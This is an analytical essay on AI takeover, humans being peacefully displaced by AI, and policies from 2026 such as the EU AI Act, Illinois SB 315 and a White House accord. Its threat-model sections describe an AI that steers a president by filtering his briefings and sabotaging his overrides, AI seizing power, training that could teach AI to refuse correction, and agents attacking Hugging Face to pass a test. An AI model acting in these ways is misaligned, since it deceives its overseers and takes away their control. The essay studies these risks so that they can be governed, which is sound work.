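Counting only existing people can justify a great deal of risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligent AI to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal, and finds that, on this view, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. If someone has 40 years left to live but could expect 1,000 if superintelligence went well, building it would raise her life expectancy at any risk of death below 96%. Barnett defends the paper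 but notes that only its simplest model gives a figure that high, and that allowing for things like the diminishing value of extra years can favour more caution. In a note to the forum version of the paper, Bostrom adds that he left out the impersonal perspective, which an overall verdict would have to include.

One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compared the paper's person-affecting approach to asking what someone should do if they don't want to die and are indifferent to killing other people. That comparison is too harsh, since failing to create people isn't killing them. But anyone who objects to a policy that would give everyone alive a wonderful life and leave nobody after them doesn't fully hold a person-affecting view.

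People can also care about what happens after they die. If most people alive want humanity to have a great future, losing it frustrates their wishes even if they never find out. Barnett doubts that these wishes are strong, citing falling birth rates, people's continued preference for cheap fuel over protecting the climate, and a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked the plainest version of the question did not find human extinction uniquely bad. This is fair evidence of people's present priorities, but weaker evidence of what they would want after thinking it over. How much people care about the future also doesn't settle how much it matters.

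Someone could accept that future people count and still deny that more is always better. Imagine that the galaxy has 100 billion stars, that people keep the resources of one, and that AI systems build nothing of value around the rest. If value grows in proportion to resources, people have kept one part in 100 billion. But value might level off, for instance like this:

V = x / (x + c)

Here x is the number of stars people have, V is the fraction of the greatest possible value they achieve, and c is the number of stars at which they achieve half of it. With one star, people achieve 99% of the greatest possible value if c is 0.01, half if c is 1, and only 0.1% if c is 1,000. In the last case, being limited to one star is a catastrophe even though value levels off as people gain more stars.

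Bales raises the same issue when he asks how far morality is insatiable, meaning that it demands vast resources for the moral project if they are available. The case for a small c is strongest for goods like art and discovery, since a civilisation with a million great symphonies may not gain much from another million. The case against levelling off is that a happy life is worth as much to the person living it however many others there are. Levelling off also applies only to good things. If AI systems filled the other stars with suffering creatures, humanity's having enough would not offset that suffering.

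### What the AI systems would build

In *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (2020, with additions in 2024), Barnett argues that an asteroid that killed everyone could end all value, whereas AI systems that replaced people would carry on a civilisation of some kind. The size of the loss therefore depends on what that civilisation is worth.

Scott Alexander imagines two extremes in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). In one, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, argue about politics, build monuments and make art that people can't understand. In the other, a machine with no consciousness turns everything into paperclips. He expects something in between. Before accepting AI systems as successors, he would want them to be conscious, to be individuals rather than a hive mind, and to care about things like art and philosophy. Any capable AI would study physics because physics is useful. But if people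 make music because of some quirk of the human brain, AI systems might not make any.

Alexander doubts that the question will go away because humans merge with AI, as some people hope. He writes that for about ten years after a computer beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but now the human adds nothing. He expects that by the time anyone can merge a brain with an AI, the result will be worse than the AI by itself.

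Barnett expects the successors to be closer to Alexander's happier story. He thinks AI systems will probably be conscious, because several physicalist theories of consciousness imply it, and that they will share many human concepts, because companies train them on human writing. He also thinks satisfying an AI system's preferences is good in itself, even if he strongly disagrees with those preferences. If he is right, a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of wellbeing or satisfied preferences, might prefer a galaxy full of AI systems to a much smaller human population.

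An AI could share human concepts without sharing human values, just as a swindler must understand trust very well to exploit it. Barnett acknowledges that a model might understand morality without caring about it, but finds this less plausible than the simple explanation that training has worked. There is also no settled test for consciousness. And even if all satisfied preferences count, a single machine that owned a galaxy of paperclips would be one satisfied mind where there could have been trillions.

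Daniel Kokotajlo replied in the same thread that relatively few people in effective altruism, the movement Barnett was criticising, are strict utilitarians who count only pleasure and pain. Someone who also values friendship, knowledge or justice has a reason to care what kind of minds inherit the future, and this need not be a prejudice in favour of humans. Preferring humans to AI systems that had all these things just as fully would be a prejudice.

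### Children and successors

Barnett thinks it would be bad for AI systems to take power by force, but that if people willingly transfer power to them through legal and economic processes, the result "will likely be morally good, or at least morally neutral". In his 2024 posts he compares AI systems to human children, whom he would also allow some control of the future even if they didn't share his exact values. Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) uses the same comparison to argue that we must free our artificial descendants to choose what they become.

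Every generation hands the world to people it can't control. Many people who lived in 1700 would be appalled by how their descendants worship, marry and vote, yet few of those descendants call the change a catastrophe. If losing control to one's successors were always terrible, every change of generation in history would have been terrible.

But children share far more with their parents than an AI system would have to share with anyone. A daughter who abandons her father's religion still gets hungry, falls in love and grieves, so she is likely to value much of what he valued. An AI system trained on human writing has learned about grief but may have nothing to grieve for. Each human generation also eventually gives up control to the next. In the story of the rich households, the grandchildren never gain control, because the AI systems that displaced their grandparents are still in charge.

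People can also choose beforehand what to create. Bales imagines a society of humans and AI systems in which the AI systems have most of the control. He suggests that, once such a society exists, this arrangement might be just if the AI systems have moral status and greatly outnumber people. It doesn't follow that people should want to create such a society. For example, if a country of 10 million people built 90 million AI citizens with the same moral standing as humans, it might owe each of them a vote. The humans would then be a permanent minority, and they could reasonably take that into account when deciding whether to build the AI citizens.

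Person-affecting views support this reply, even though they are otherwise the best defence of peaceful displacement. If never existing doesn't harm a person, it doesn't harm an AI system either. A total utilitarian can't make this argument, because total utilitarianism counts failing to create billions of happy AI systems as a great loss.

The choice matters more if nobody can undo it. In the thread on Barnett's posts, Emre Kaplan argued that AI will probably change the world irreversibly, so we should take time to learn more first. Kaplan thought making "utopia" 2% more likely than "mediocrity" would matter far more than reaching utopia ten years sooner. If the future lasts a billion years and mediocrity is worth half as much as utopia, the 2% is worth about a million times more than the ten years. Barnett replied that the same reasoning would have favoured delaying the Industrial Revolution.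 Another commenter answered that a delay might have been right if people could have learned something from it, since we know only in hindsight that industrialisation went well. Kaplan's argument is strongest if a delay would produce useful knowledge, and it is weakest for people who would die before the delay ended.

Barnett also asks whether anyone can be sure that values will ever become permanently fixed. Perhaps the aims of AI systems will keep changing, as human cultures do. People wouldn't regain any influence, but the loss of value might not be permanent. A dull AI civilisation could become a wonderful one after ten thousand years, or the reverse.

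### Governing ourselves

People may also lose something important when they stop running their own affairs, even if somebody else runs them better. In an interview with Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, describes how kings who once had absolute power became figureheads with little freedom to act. A figurehead can live in a palace and enjoy everyone's respect. If all of humanity lived like that, nobody would be poor or afraid, but people would no longer decide what kind of civilisation they belonged to.

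A utilitarian can reply that people value self-government mainly because other rulers have treated them badly. On this view, if AI systems governed wisely and people were content, there might be little to object to. The reply explains much of the value of voting, but perhaps not all of it. A woman whose wise brother chose her career, her husband and her home might be happier than if she had chosen for herself, but many people would still think she had lost something by not making those choices.

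On this view, whether people can take power back matters a great deal. One commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* suggests making an AI system a "guardian" branch of a world government for a fixed term, after which people could keep it, elect a different model or end the arrangement. If people really had that choice, they would still be governing themselves, as voters do when they elect a president. The rich households don't have that choice, because their AI systems never come up for election.

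People who kept Earth while AI systems settled the galaxy would still govern themselves. Even losing self-government would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. If self-government is one good among many, losing it could be a serious moral loss and still leave most of the future's value intact. The loss would count as an existential catastrophe only if self-government made up most of that value, or if other goods were worth little without it.

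Who had control before also matters. Bales observes that a cruel dictator losing control of society is different from people losing democratic control. Most people have no self-government to lose if the alternative to AI systems is a tyrant.

### Human rulers and AI rulers

Davidson (2025) asks whether a person who took over the world with AI would use the future better than an AI system that took it over for itself. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he labels a rough research note, he leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad.

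He starts from the claim that the AI systems of early 2025 were kinder, more patient and more honest than most people, which he attributes to training. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, and ordinary life often still does. AI companies try to reward only good behaviour, and they can watch an AI system far more closely than parents can watch a child.

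The comparison should be between the AI systems and the people that would seize power, not between the average of each, because most AI systems and most people never would. Suppose 80% of AI systems would score 90 for how well they would use the future and 20% would score −50, while half of all people would score 60 and half 40. The average AI system would score 62 and the average person 50. But if only the worse kind of each seizes power, the choice is between an AI system that scores −50 and a person who scores 40.

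Davidson agrees that this makes AI takeover look worse, since it suggests that safety training has failed. But he thinks the effect is moderate, because whether an AI system seizes power depends more on whether it respects laws and other people's wishes than on what it ultimately wants. A benevolent AI system might take over because it was sure it could do good. If two-thirds of the AI systems that seized power were the better kind, their average score would be about 43, slightly above the person's.

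The same selection makes human takeover look worse. Davidson expects anyone who seizes the world to be unusually likely to have "dark triad" traits, meaning narcissism, ruthless manipulation and psychopathy. He also thinks people are more likely than AI systems to be sadistic or vengeful. But he notes that many bad people behave badly to get something, and a dictator who already had everything might treat people better. He thinks an AI system would make fewer disastrous mistakes, such as in dealing with threats, though a person who listened to AI advice could avoid them too.

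Some of Davidson's own caveats count against AI systems. Companies increasingly train them on tasks such as programming, with automatic scoring that rewards success and not kindness. He lists drives this training might produce, such as a strong desire to solve hard problems and an aversion to anything not strictly needed for the task. A civilisation built around those drives could waste much of the future, although he still expects it to create a good deal of value. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, by agents working hard to pass a test, partly supports this worry. An AI system's good manners in conversation are not enough to predict how it will behave on a long task.

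When the essay appeared on an online forum under the title *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, several commenters rejected its starting point. One argued that AI systems often learn goals quite different from the ones their trainers intended, such as looking for rulers in medical images instead of tumours. Another said that an AI system able to take over would behave well during training whatever its goals, so its good behaviour is little evidence of its values. If it is easy to give AI systems the goals we intend, one that seized power might still have mostly good values, but if it is hard, we can infer little about such a system from Davidson's evidence from polite chatbots.

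Commenters also argued that an AI takeover would be more likely to cause human extinction than a human seizing power, because hardly any competent person wants everyone dead. People who survived under a tyrant might one day replace him, which extinction would rule out. One reply was that nobody in history has had enough power to do without other people. Hitler protected his inner circle partly because he needed their cooperation, and if machines could have replaced them, he might have killed far more people.

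Another commenter pointed out that dictators rarely have strong wishes about other galaxies. A human tyrant might make life miserable for the people near him and leave most of the universe to people living good lives. For anyone who thinks that more good is always better, those good lives could matter more than anything the tyrant did on Earth. But a tyrant who wanted to live for as long as physics allows would have a reason to send out probes and hoard every star's energy for himself.

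Davidson compares two kinds of seizure, so his argument only partly applies to the peaceful case. AI systems that grow rich by honest trade don't have to be willing to seize anything, and they might be closer to the average AI system than to the worst. But competition would favour those that reinvested the most, whether or not they cared about anything worthwhile.

All these comparisons require a realistic estimate of what people would do if they stayed in control. Barnett's example is factory farming, which people run without any AI system forcing them to. One commenter wasn't confident that a future in which the US government controlled the world with AI would be good, let alone one ruled by a single person. Suppose the best possible future is worth 100, a typical future under human control is worth 20 and a future run by AI systems is worth 15. Losing control to AI systems would then lower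 the future's value by 5, but even permanent human control would leave it 80 short of the best possible future. If a typical human future were worth 80 instead, losing control to the same AI systems would reduce its value by 65.

Humans can stay in control throughout the future and still lose most of the value it could have had. It also matters whether one tyrant or eight billion citizens hold that control, whether they can change their minds after a mistake, and how they treat animals and any AI systems able to suffer.

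## How each route can lead to the other, and measures that trade them off

Either route can lead to the other. A dictator who uses AI to take over a country may later lose the country to that AI, and people who have peacefully left most decisions to AI may have no means of stopping a coup. Measures against one danger can also make another worse.

### A ruler becomes a figurehead

The president whose robots closed parliament later replaced his generals and aides with AI. Those officials might have deposed him, but they were also the people who could have told him that something was wrong with the AI.

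Suppose the government makes 1,000 important decisions a day and the president has time to study ten. His AI chooses which ten he sees and writes the briefing on each. When he overrules it, the results tend to be bad, and he can't tell whether the AI was right or arranged the failure. After a few years he approves whatever it recommends. If the AI is misaligned, it now runs the country, although the president still signs the orders.

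O'Connell, Ishan and colleagues call this "takeover from within" in *Paths to failure*, a preliminary map of how AI might become uncontrollable. They expect the people in charge to depend more and more on the AI as it becomes more capable, until it no longer needs them. Nobody would have to stage a second coup, and citizens would face the same police and robots as before.

A ruler can depend on AI without losing control of it. A king who can't read depends on his scribes, but if he employs several who dislike one another, he can have one check another's letters. A modern ruler could likewise buy AI from several makers and use each system to check the others. But each new maker would learn something about how he holds power, and an AI able to expose another AI's misconduct could also help a rival depose him. Using fewer makers would reduce these risks but make it harder to protect himself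 from AI.

### Fear of a rival, and fear of AI

A government may deploy AI it doesn't trust because it fears what a rival would do with a lead. Suppose it values winning the race with AI it controls at 100, and losing control of its AI at 0. If it tests its AI properly, the AI will be safe, but the rival has a 40% chance of winning. If it skips the tests, the rival's chance falls to 10%, but the government's own AI has a 20% chance of escaping control.

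If the rival's victory is also worth 0, testing is worth 60 and skipping the tests is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72, so the government skips them. The rival has the same reason to skip its own tests. But if the government expected a victorious rival to treat it decently and valued that outcome at 50, testing would be worth 80 and skipping 77, so it would test.

Promises about what the winner will do can therefore make AI safer, if the loser believes them. Forethought suggests that the US could offer to share power and benefits with China and respect its sovereignty if China lets the US go first. The US would gain too, since a guaranteed 80% of a very large pie is better than an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing. But it would be hard to make the promise credible, because China could no longer enforce it once the US had won.

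In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies complained of competitive pressure in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes one signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who thinks competition rewards whichever company or country moves fastest and accepts the most risk. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a similar consensus that no lab can realistically slow down alone. People at these companies know the pressure first-hand, but the belief is also convenient for anyone who would rather not slow down.

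Fear of AI can concentrate power in a government. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for several weeks because of US export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. These restrictions may have been prudent, but officials who decide who can use the strongest AI are well placed to keep it for a small group. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies urged the president to publish the government's framework for reviewing frontier models, objecting to a confidential process that gives the government priority access.

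### People lose the means to resist

For ordinary commercial reasons, people could gradually lose the sources of influence that Stead and Hobbs list, such as their labour, spending and military service.

If the night of martial law in Seoul happened thirty years later, after AI had taken over policing, broadcasting and most of the army, citizens could still gather outside parliament and lawmakers could still vote. But there would be no reluctant soldiers to arrive late, and a strike would stop nothing. Switching off the AI would also shut down the hospitals and the food supply, because nobody would have kept the older systems running.

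Whoever gives the orders that night may have had no part in the thirty years of automation. It could be a president, a company executive or an AI system that has only just gained a reason to take power. A long period in which nobody has abused people's weakness is therefore poor evidence that nobody will.

Anyone attempting this might still have to defeat other AI systems, whose owners would have their own reasons to resist. People could also keep some protection, for instance by requiring human crews in a quarter of the capital's garrison. A rich country could easily afford this, but it would have to act while its citizens still had the influence to insist on it.

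### Whether everything ends with one misaligned AI

O'Connell and colleagues argue that these changes tend in one direction. They classify futures by how independently AI acts and whether one power dominates, which gives four combinations:

- many powers using AI that people still direct, as today;
- many independent AI systems, which together might break civilisation down;
- one company or state that uses AI to rule the world;
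- one misaligned AI that rules the world itself.

They think the first three are unstable and lead to the fourth. Their "singleton attractor hypothesis" is that all AI systems eventually converge on one goal. If several systems keep improving themselves at different speeds, the fastest pulls ahead. Human rivals often gain by cooperating because each has skills the other lacks, but a sufficiently intelligent AI could acquire any skill itself, so it would gain nothing from cooperating with weaker systems that have different goals. A human ruler who won instead would become a figurehead.

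Whether a difference in speed produces a single winner depends on how easily others can copy the leader. If the leader's abilities double every six months and rivals can match each advance a year later, the leader is never more than four times as capable as its rivals, however long this continues. Weaker systems could also still have something to offer, because even an AI that is better at everything has limited computing time and could gain by paying others to do its less valuable work.

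The comparison with human history, which they offer as further evidence, doesn't support the prediction of a single ruler either. They point out that humans exterminated the other hominid species and shaped the Earth to suit themselves, but humans did this while divided into thousands of groups with different aims. The example is a reason to expect AI systems to displace people, but it provides little evidence about whether one of those systems would then displace the rest.

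Even if one goal came to dominate, the AI pursuing it could still be aligned with someone, such as a parliament or a dictator. Concluding that it will be misaligned requires also assuming that nobody learns to give such systems the intended goals.

Powerful people might also stop the process before it reached that point. A ruler who benefits from the existing order has good reason to fear AI that could overturn it. Forethought argues that the leaders of the US and China would probably not want an economy that doubled every six months, because it would threaten their positions. A ruler might allow AI that monitors dissidents and translates documents, but forbid any that could command an army or design its own successor.

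Whether a dictator could keep restraining AI depends on his rivals. If three dictators each control a third of the world, one who restrains AI may lose to the others. A single dictator who controls everything can hold AI back without losing a race, although an AI that offered to cure his ageing might still tempt him. So the third arrangement may be most stable when human power is most concentrated. This weakens the hypothesis, but the alternative is a lasting human tyranny.

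### Seven measures and their side effects

A single centralised AI project would have no competitors, so it could slow down or stop to fix faults. It would also put the strongest AI under one organisation, which Forethought thinks might grow into something like a world government. Forethought prefers versions that divide control, for example among a coalition of democracies. It cites Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global satellite communications network, whose founders began with temporary agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later. Merging companies could also speed up AI development at the worst moment, because pooling their existing computers would roughly triple the computing power available for the largest training runs. And if the project's AI turned against people, nobody outside would have an equally capable AI to stop it.

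Openly released models, which anyone can download and run, have nearly the opposite effects. A parliament could examine the president's claims using AI that he couldn't switch off, and independent researchers could check the models for hidden loyalties. But nobody can recall a released model if it proves dangerous. The programmer Simon Willison describes a 2026 dispute in which Anthropic warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks but insisted it had never advocated a ban on open models. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* notes that the pacing letter appeared only days after the same labs had championed openness.

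Openness also spreads power less than it seems to. Stead and Hobbs point out that a developer could make its AI available to everyone and still capture nearly all the economic benefit. Most people would have to rent computers to run the best open models, and Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026. Cheap, widely available AI would probably also replace workers faster.

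An AI that obeys its owner in everything can't take power for itself, because the owner can always tell it to stop, but the same obedience makes it ideal for carrying out a coup. An AI that refuses unlawful orders is a better check on its owner, but training it to refuse some orders might teach it to refuse correction as well. One compromise is an AI that may decline to shoot protesters but never resists being switched off. A general who wanted the protesters shot could then switch it off and retrain it to comply, so the rules would have to prevent him from retraining it alone. Refusing only unlawful orders also wouldn't stop a ruler who controlled the legislature, because he could make the order lawful.

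Neither kind of AI prevents peaceful displacement, in which AI systems come to steer the future without intruding on anyone. For example, a law-abiding AI manager can reinvest a company's profits forever. Forethought suggests that giving AI good values could make the result less bad, since an AI with some concern for people might leave them Earth, as in the earlier galaxy case. But Forethought also sees a trade-off between giving AI values of its own and making it easy to correct.

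Slower development gives people more time to find faults and courts and parliaments more time to adapt, but it would only postpone peaceful displacement. In the earlier growth example, AI-held wealth equals human wealth after about 17 years, and a five-year pause at the start would delay that to about 22. Those five years would be valuable if people used them to secure shares and legal protections while their labour still gave them bargaining power. Enforcing a slowdown also creates a danger, because an authority that can stop anyone from training AI could exempt itself.

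Limits on what AI systems can own address peaceful displacement more directly. If AI systems can't own property, they can't build up fortunes in their own names. But the returns then go to their human owners, who may be few, and an AI with no property has less to lose by attacking people, so Assadi, like Salib and Goldstein, wants to allow it some. A ban also wouldn't prevent an AI from directing a pension fund for its own purposes. Forethought suggests making early decisions about AI rights expire after perhaps 20 years unless legislators renew them. This would let legislators correct mistakes, provided the AI systems had not gained a say in the renewal.

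Widely shared capital would make it harder for a small group to own everything. Suppose a public fund owns 30% of all AI companies, which grow at 30% a year, and spends 3% of its value each year on payments to citizens. If the other owners spend nothing, the fund still owns about 9% of the companies after 50 years, far more than people keep in the earlier example. But whoever appoints the fund's managers controls enormous wealth, and a president who captured the government would capture the fund too. Many separate funds would protect people's influence better, if citizens could move their money between them.

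Rules for claiming resources in space could stop a country or company from turning a temporary lead into a permanent one. Forethought expects the default to be "seizers keepers", where whoever arrives first keeps what they take. It proposes new laws or treaties that would require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system, or allow such travel only for verified scientific purposes. These rules are among the few measures that cover resources nobody yet owns, which AI systems could otherwise take without depriving an owner. They would do little to prevent an AI seizure on Earth, and they would last only as long as somebody could enforce them.

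### Four policies in 2026

The European Union has the strongest legal powers of the four. According to the European Commission's published text of the AI Act, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model for systemic risks, appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses can face a fine. Article 93, which came into force on 2 August 2026, lets the Commission ask a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. A recall would do little about copies of an open model that people had already downloaded.

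The Act defines systemic risk broadly enough to include harm to society as a whole, so it might in principle cover peaceful displacement. The accompanying code of practice is narrower. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies must always assess loss of control, which the code defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A society could gradually hand its decisions to a thousand models without meeting that definition, because somebody could still shut down each one. The code lists concentration of power only as an example of further risks for companies to consider.

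The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model helps create or release a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. From 2028, developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing these risks and hire independent auditors every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit requirement unique among the state laws. The state disclosure requirement and whistleblower obligations start on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*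 (2026).

This is aimed at AI that escapes control. A coup with obedient AI mostly falls outside it, since the human giving the orders provides the oversight, and the law excludes the lawful activity of the federal government. Developers do have to explain how they prevent unauthorised changes to unreleased models, including by insiders. That might catch an engineer planting a hidden loyalty, but would be less likely to catch a chief executive with the authority to approve the change. Peaceful displacement is not covered at all, because it involves no single incident and perhaps no injury.

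On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments: internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee. The controls cover areas like cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and are meant to keep models from hacking other systems. The accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised part of its message as "police yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common auditor and specifies no single testing method.

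The accord's stated aim is to make technology behave "as intended". That would help prevent AI from seizing power if the companies keep their word. It wouldn't stop an executive who intended to take power, or keep people from gradually losing influence to AI that did exactly what its buyers wanted.

*Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. It doesn't call for a slowdown now. Zvi reports that 1,224 people had signed it by the day after its release, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. By one count, about 4% of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI teams had signed, though they included several chief scientists and Anthropic's chief executive.

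The letter mainly warns about AI that improves faster than people can understand or control it. It also says that society may need time to address "emerging risks", which could include peaceful displacement. Nate Soares complains that the phrase is ambiguous because it could mean either models that break out of secure systems or AI that outcompetes humanity altogether. Zvi replies that the ambiguity is deliberate, so that people with different fears can sign.

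### Where the measures conflict

The table puts the seven measures, with obedience and refusal separated, beside the four policies. The entries are judgments about likely effects.

| Measure or policy | Human concentration of power | AI seizure | Peaceful displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single centralised project | Worse, unless several parties share control | Less racing, but no outside AI to help if it fails | Could limit it, if those in charge want to |
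| Openly released models | Breaks a monopoly on models but not on chips | Worse, because nobody can recall them | Probably faster |
| AI that obeys its owner in everything | Worse | Better, if the obedience is real | Little effect |
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Better while the law restrains rulers | Depends on whether it accepts correction | Little effect |
| Slower development | Depends on who enforces it | Better | Delays it |
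| Limits on AI ownership | May enrich a few human owners | AI has less to lose by attacking | Slower, unless AI directs human-owned wealth |
| Widely shared capital | Better if control is shared too | Little effect | Slower if people reinvest |
| Rules for space resources | Makes a lead less permanent | Little effect | Better while someone can enforce them |
| EU powers over models | Some outside check on companies | Covered | Possible in principle, but not specified |
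| Illinois SB 315 | Mostly outside its scope | Covered | Not covered |
| White House accord | Not addressed directly | Covered by voluntary promises | Not covered |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Not addressed directly | Main concern | Might buy time |

Most of the conflicts between the first two columns arise because someone has to hold the power to stop a dangerous AI. If nobody holds it, a rogue system keeps running, but an official who can switch off every AI system in a country can also switch off the ones that parliament uses to investigate him.

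Making AI easier to stop than to use would reduce the conflict between preventing a power grab and preventing loss of control. Suppose five bodies, including a court and a parliamentary committee, oversee an army's AI. Any one of them can pause it for a week, but four must agree before it can operate inside the country. A president would then need the support of four bodies to use it for a coup, while any overseer who noticed it misbehaving could halt it. But an enemy could also pause the army's AI for a week by bribing one overseer.

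Limiting what AIs can own and sharing capital widely work better together, because the first keeps wealth in human hands and the second keeps it from concentrating among a few people. Neither helps if people stop checking what their AI managers do. The right to pause AI has the same weakness. Overseers have an obvious reason to order a pause if AI breaks into a bank, but no clear moment to do so if AI runs the bank better than people did and pays larger dividends every year.
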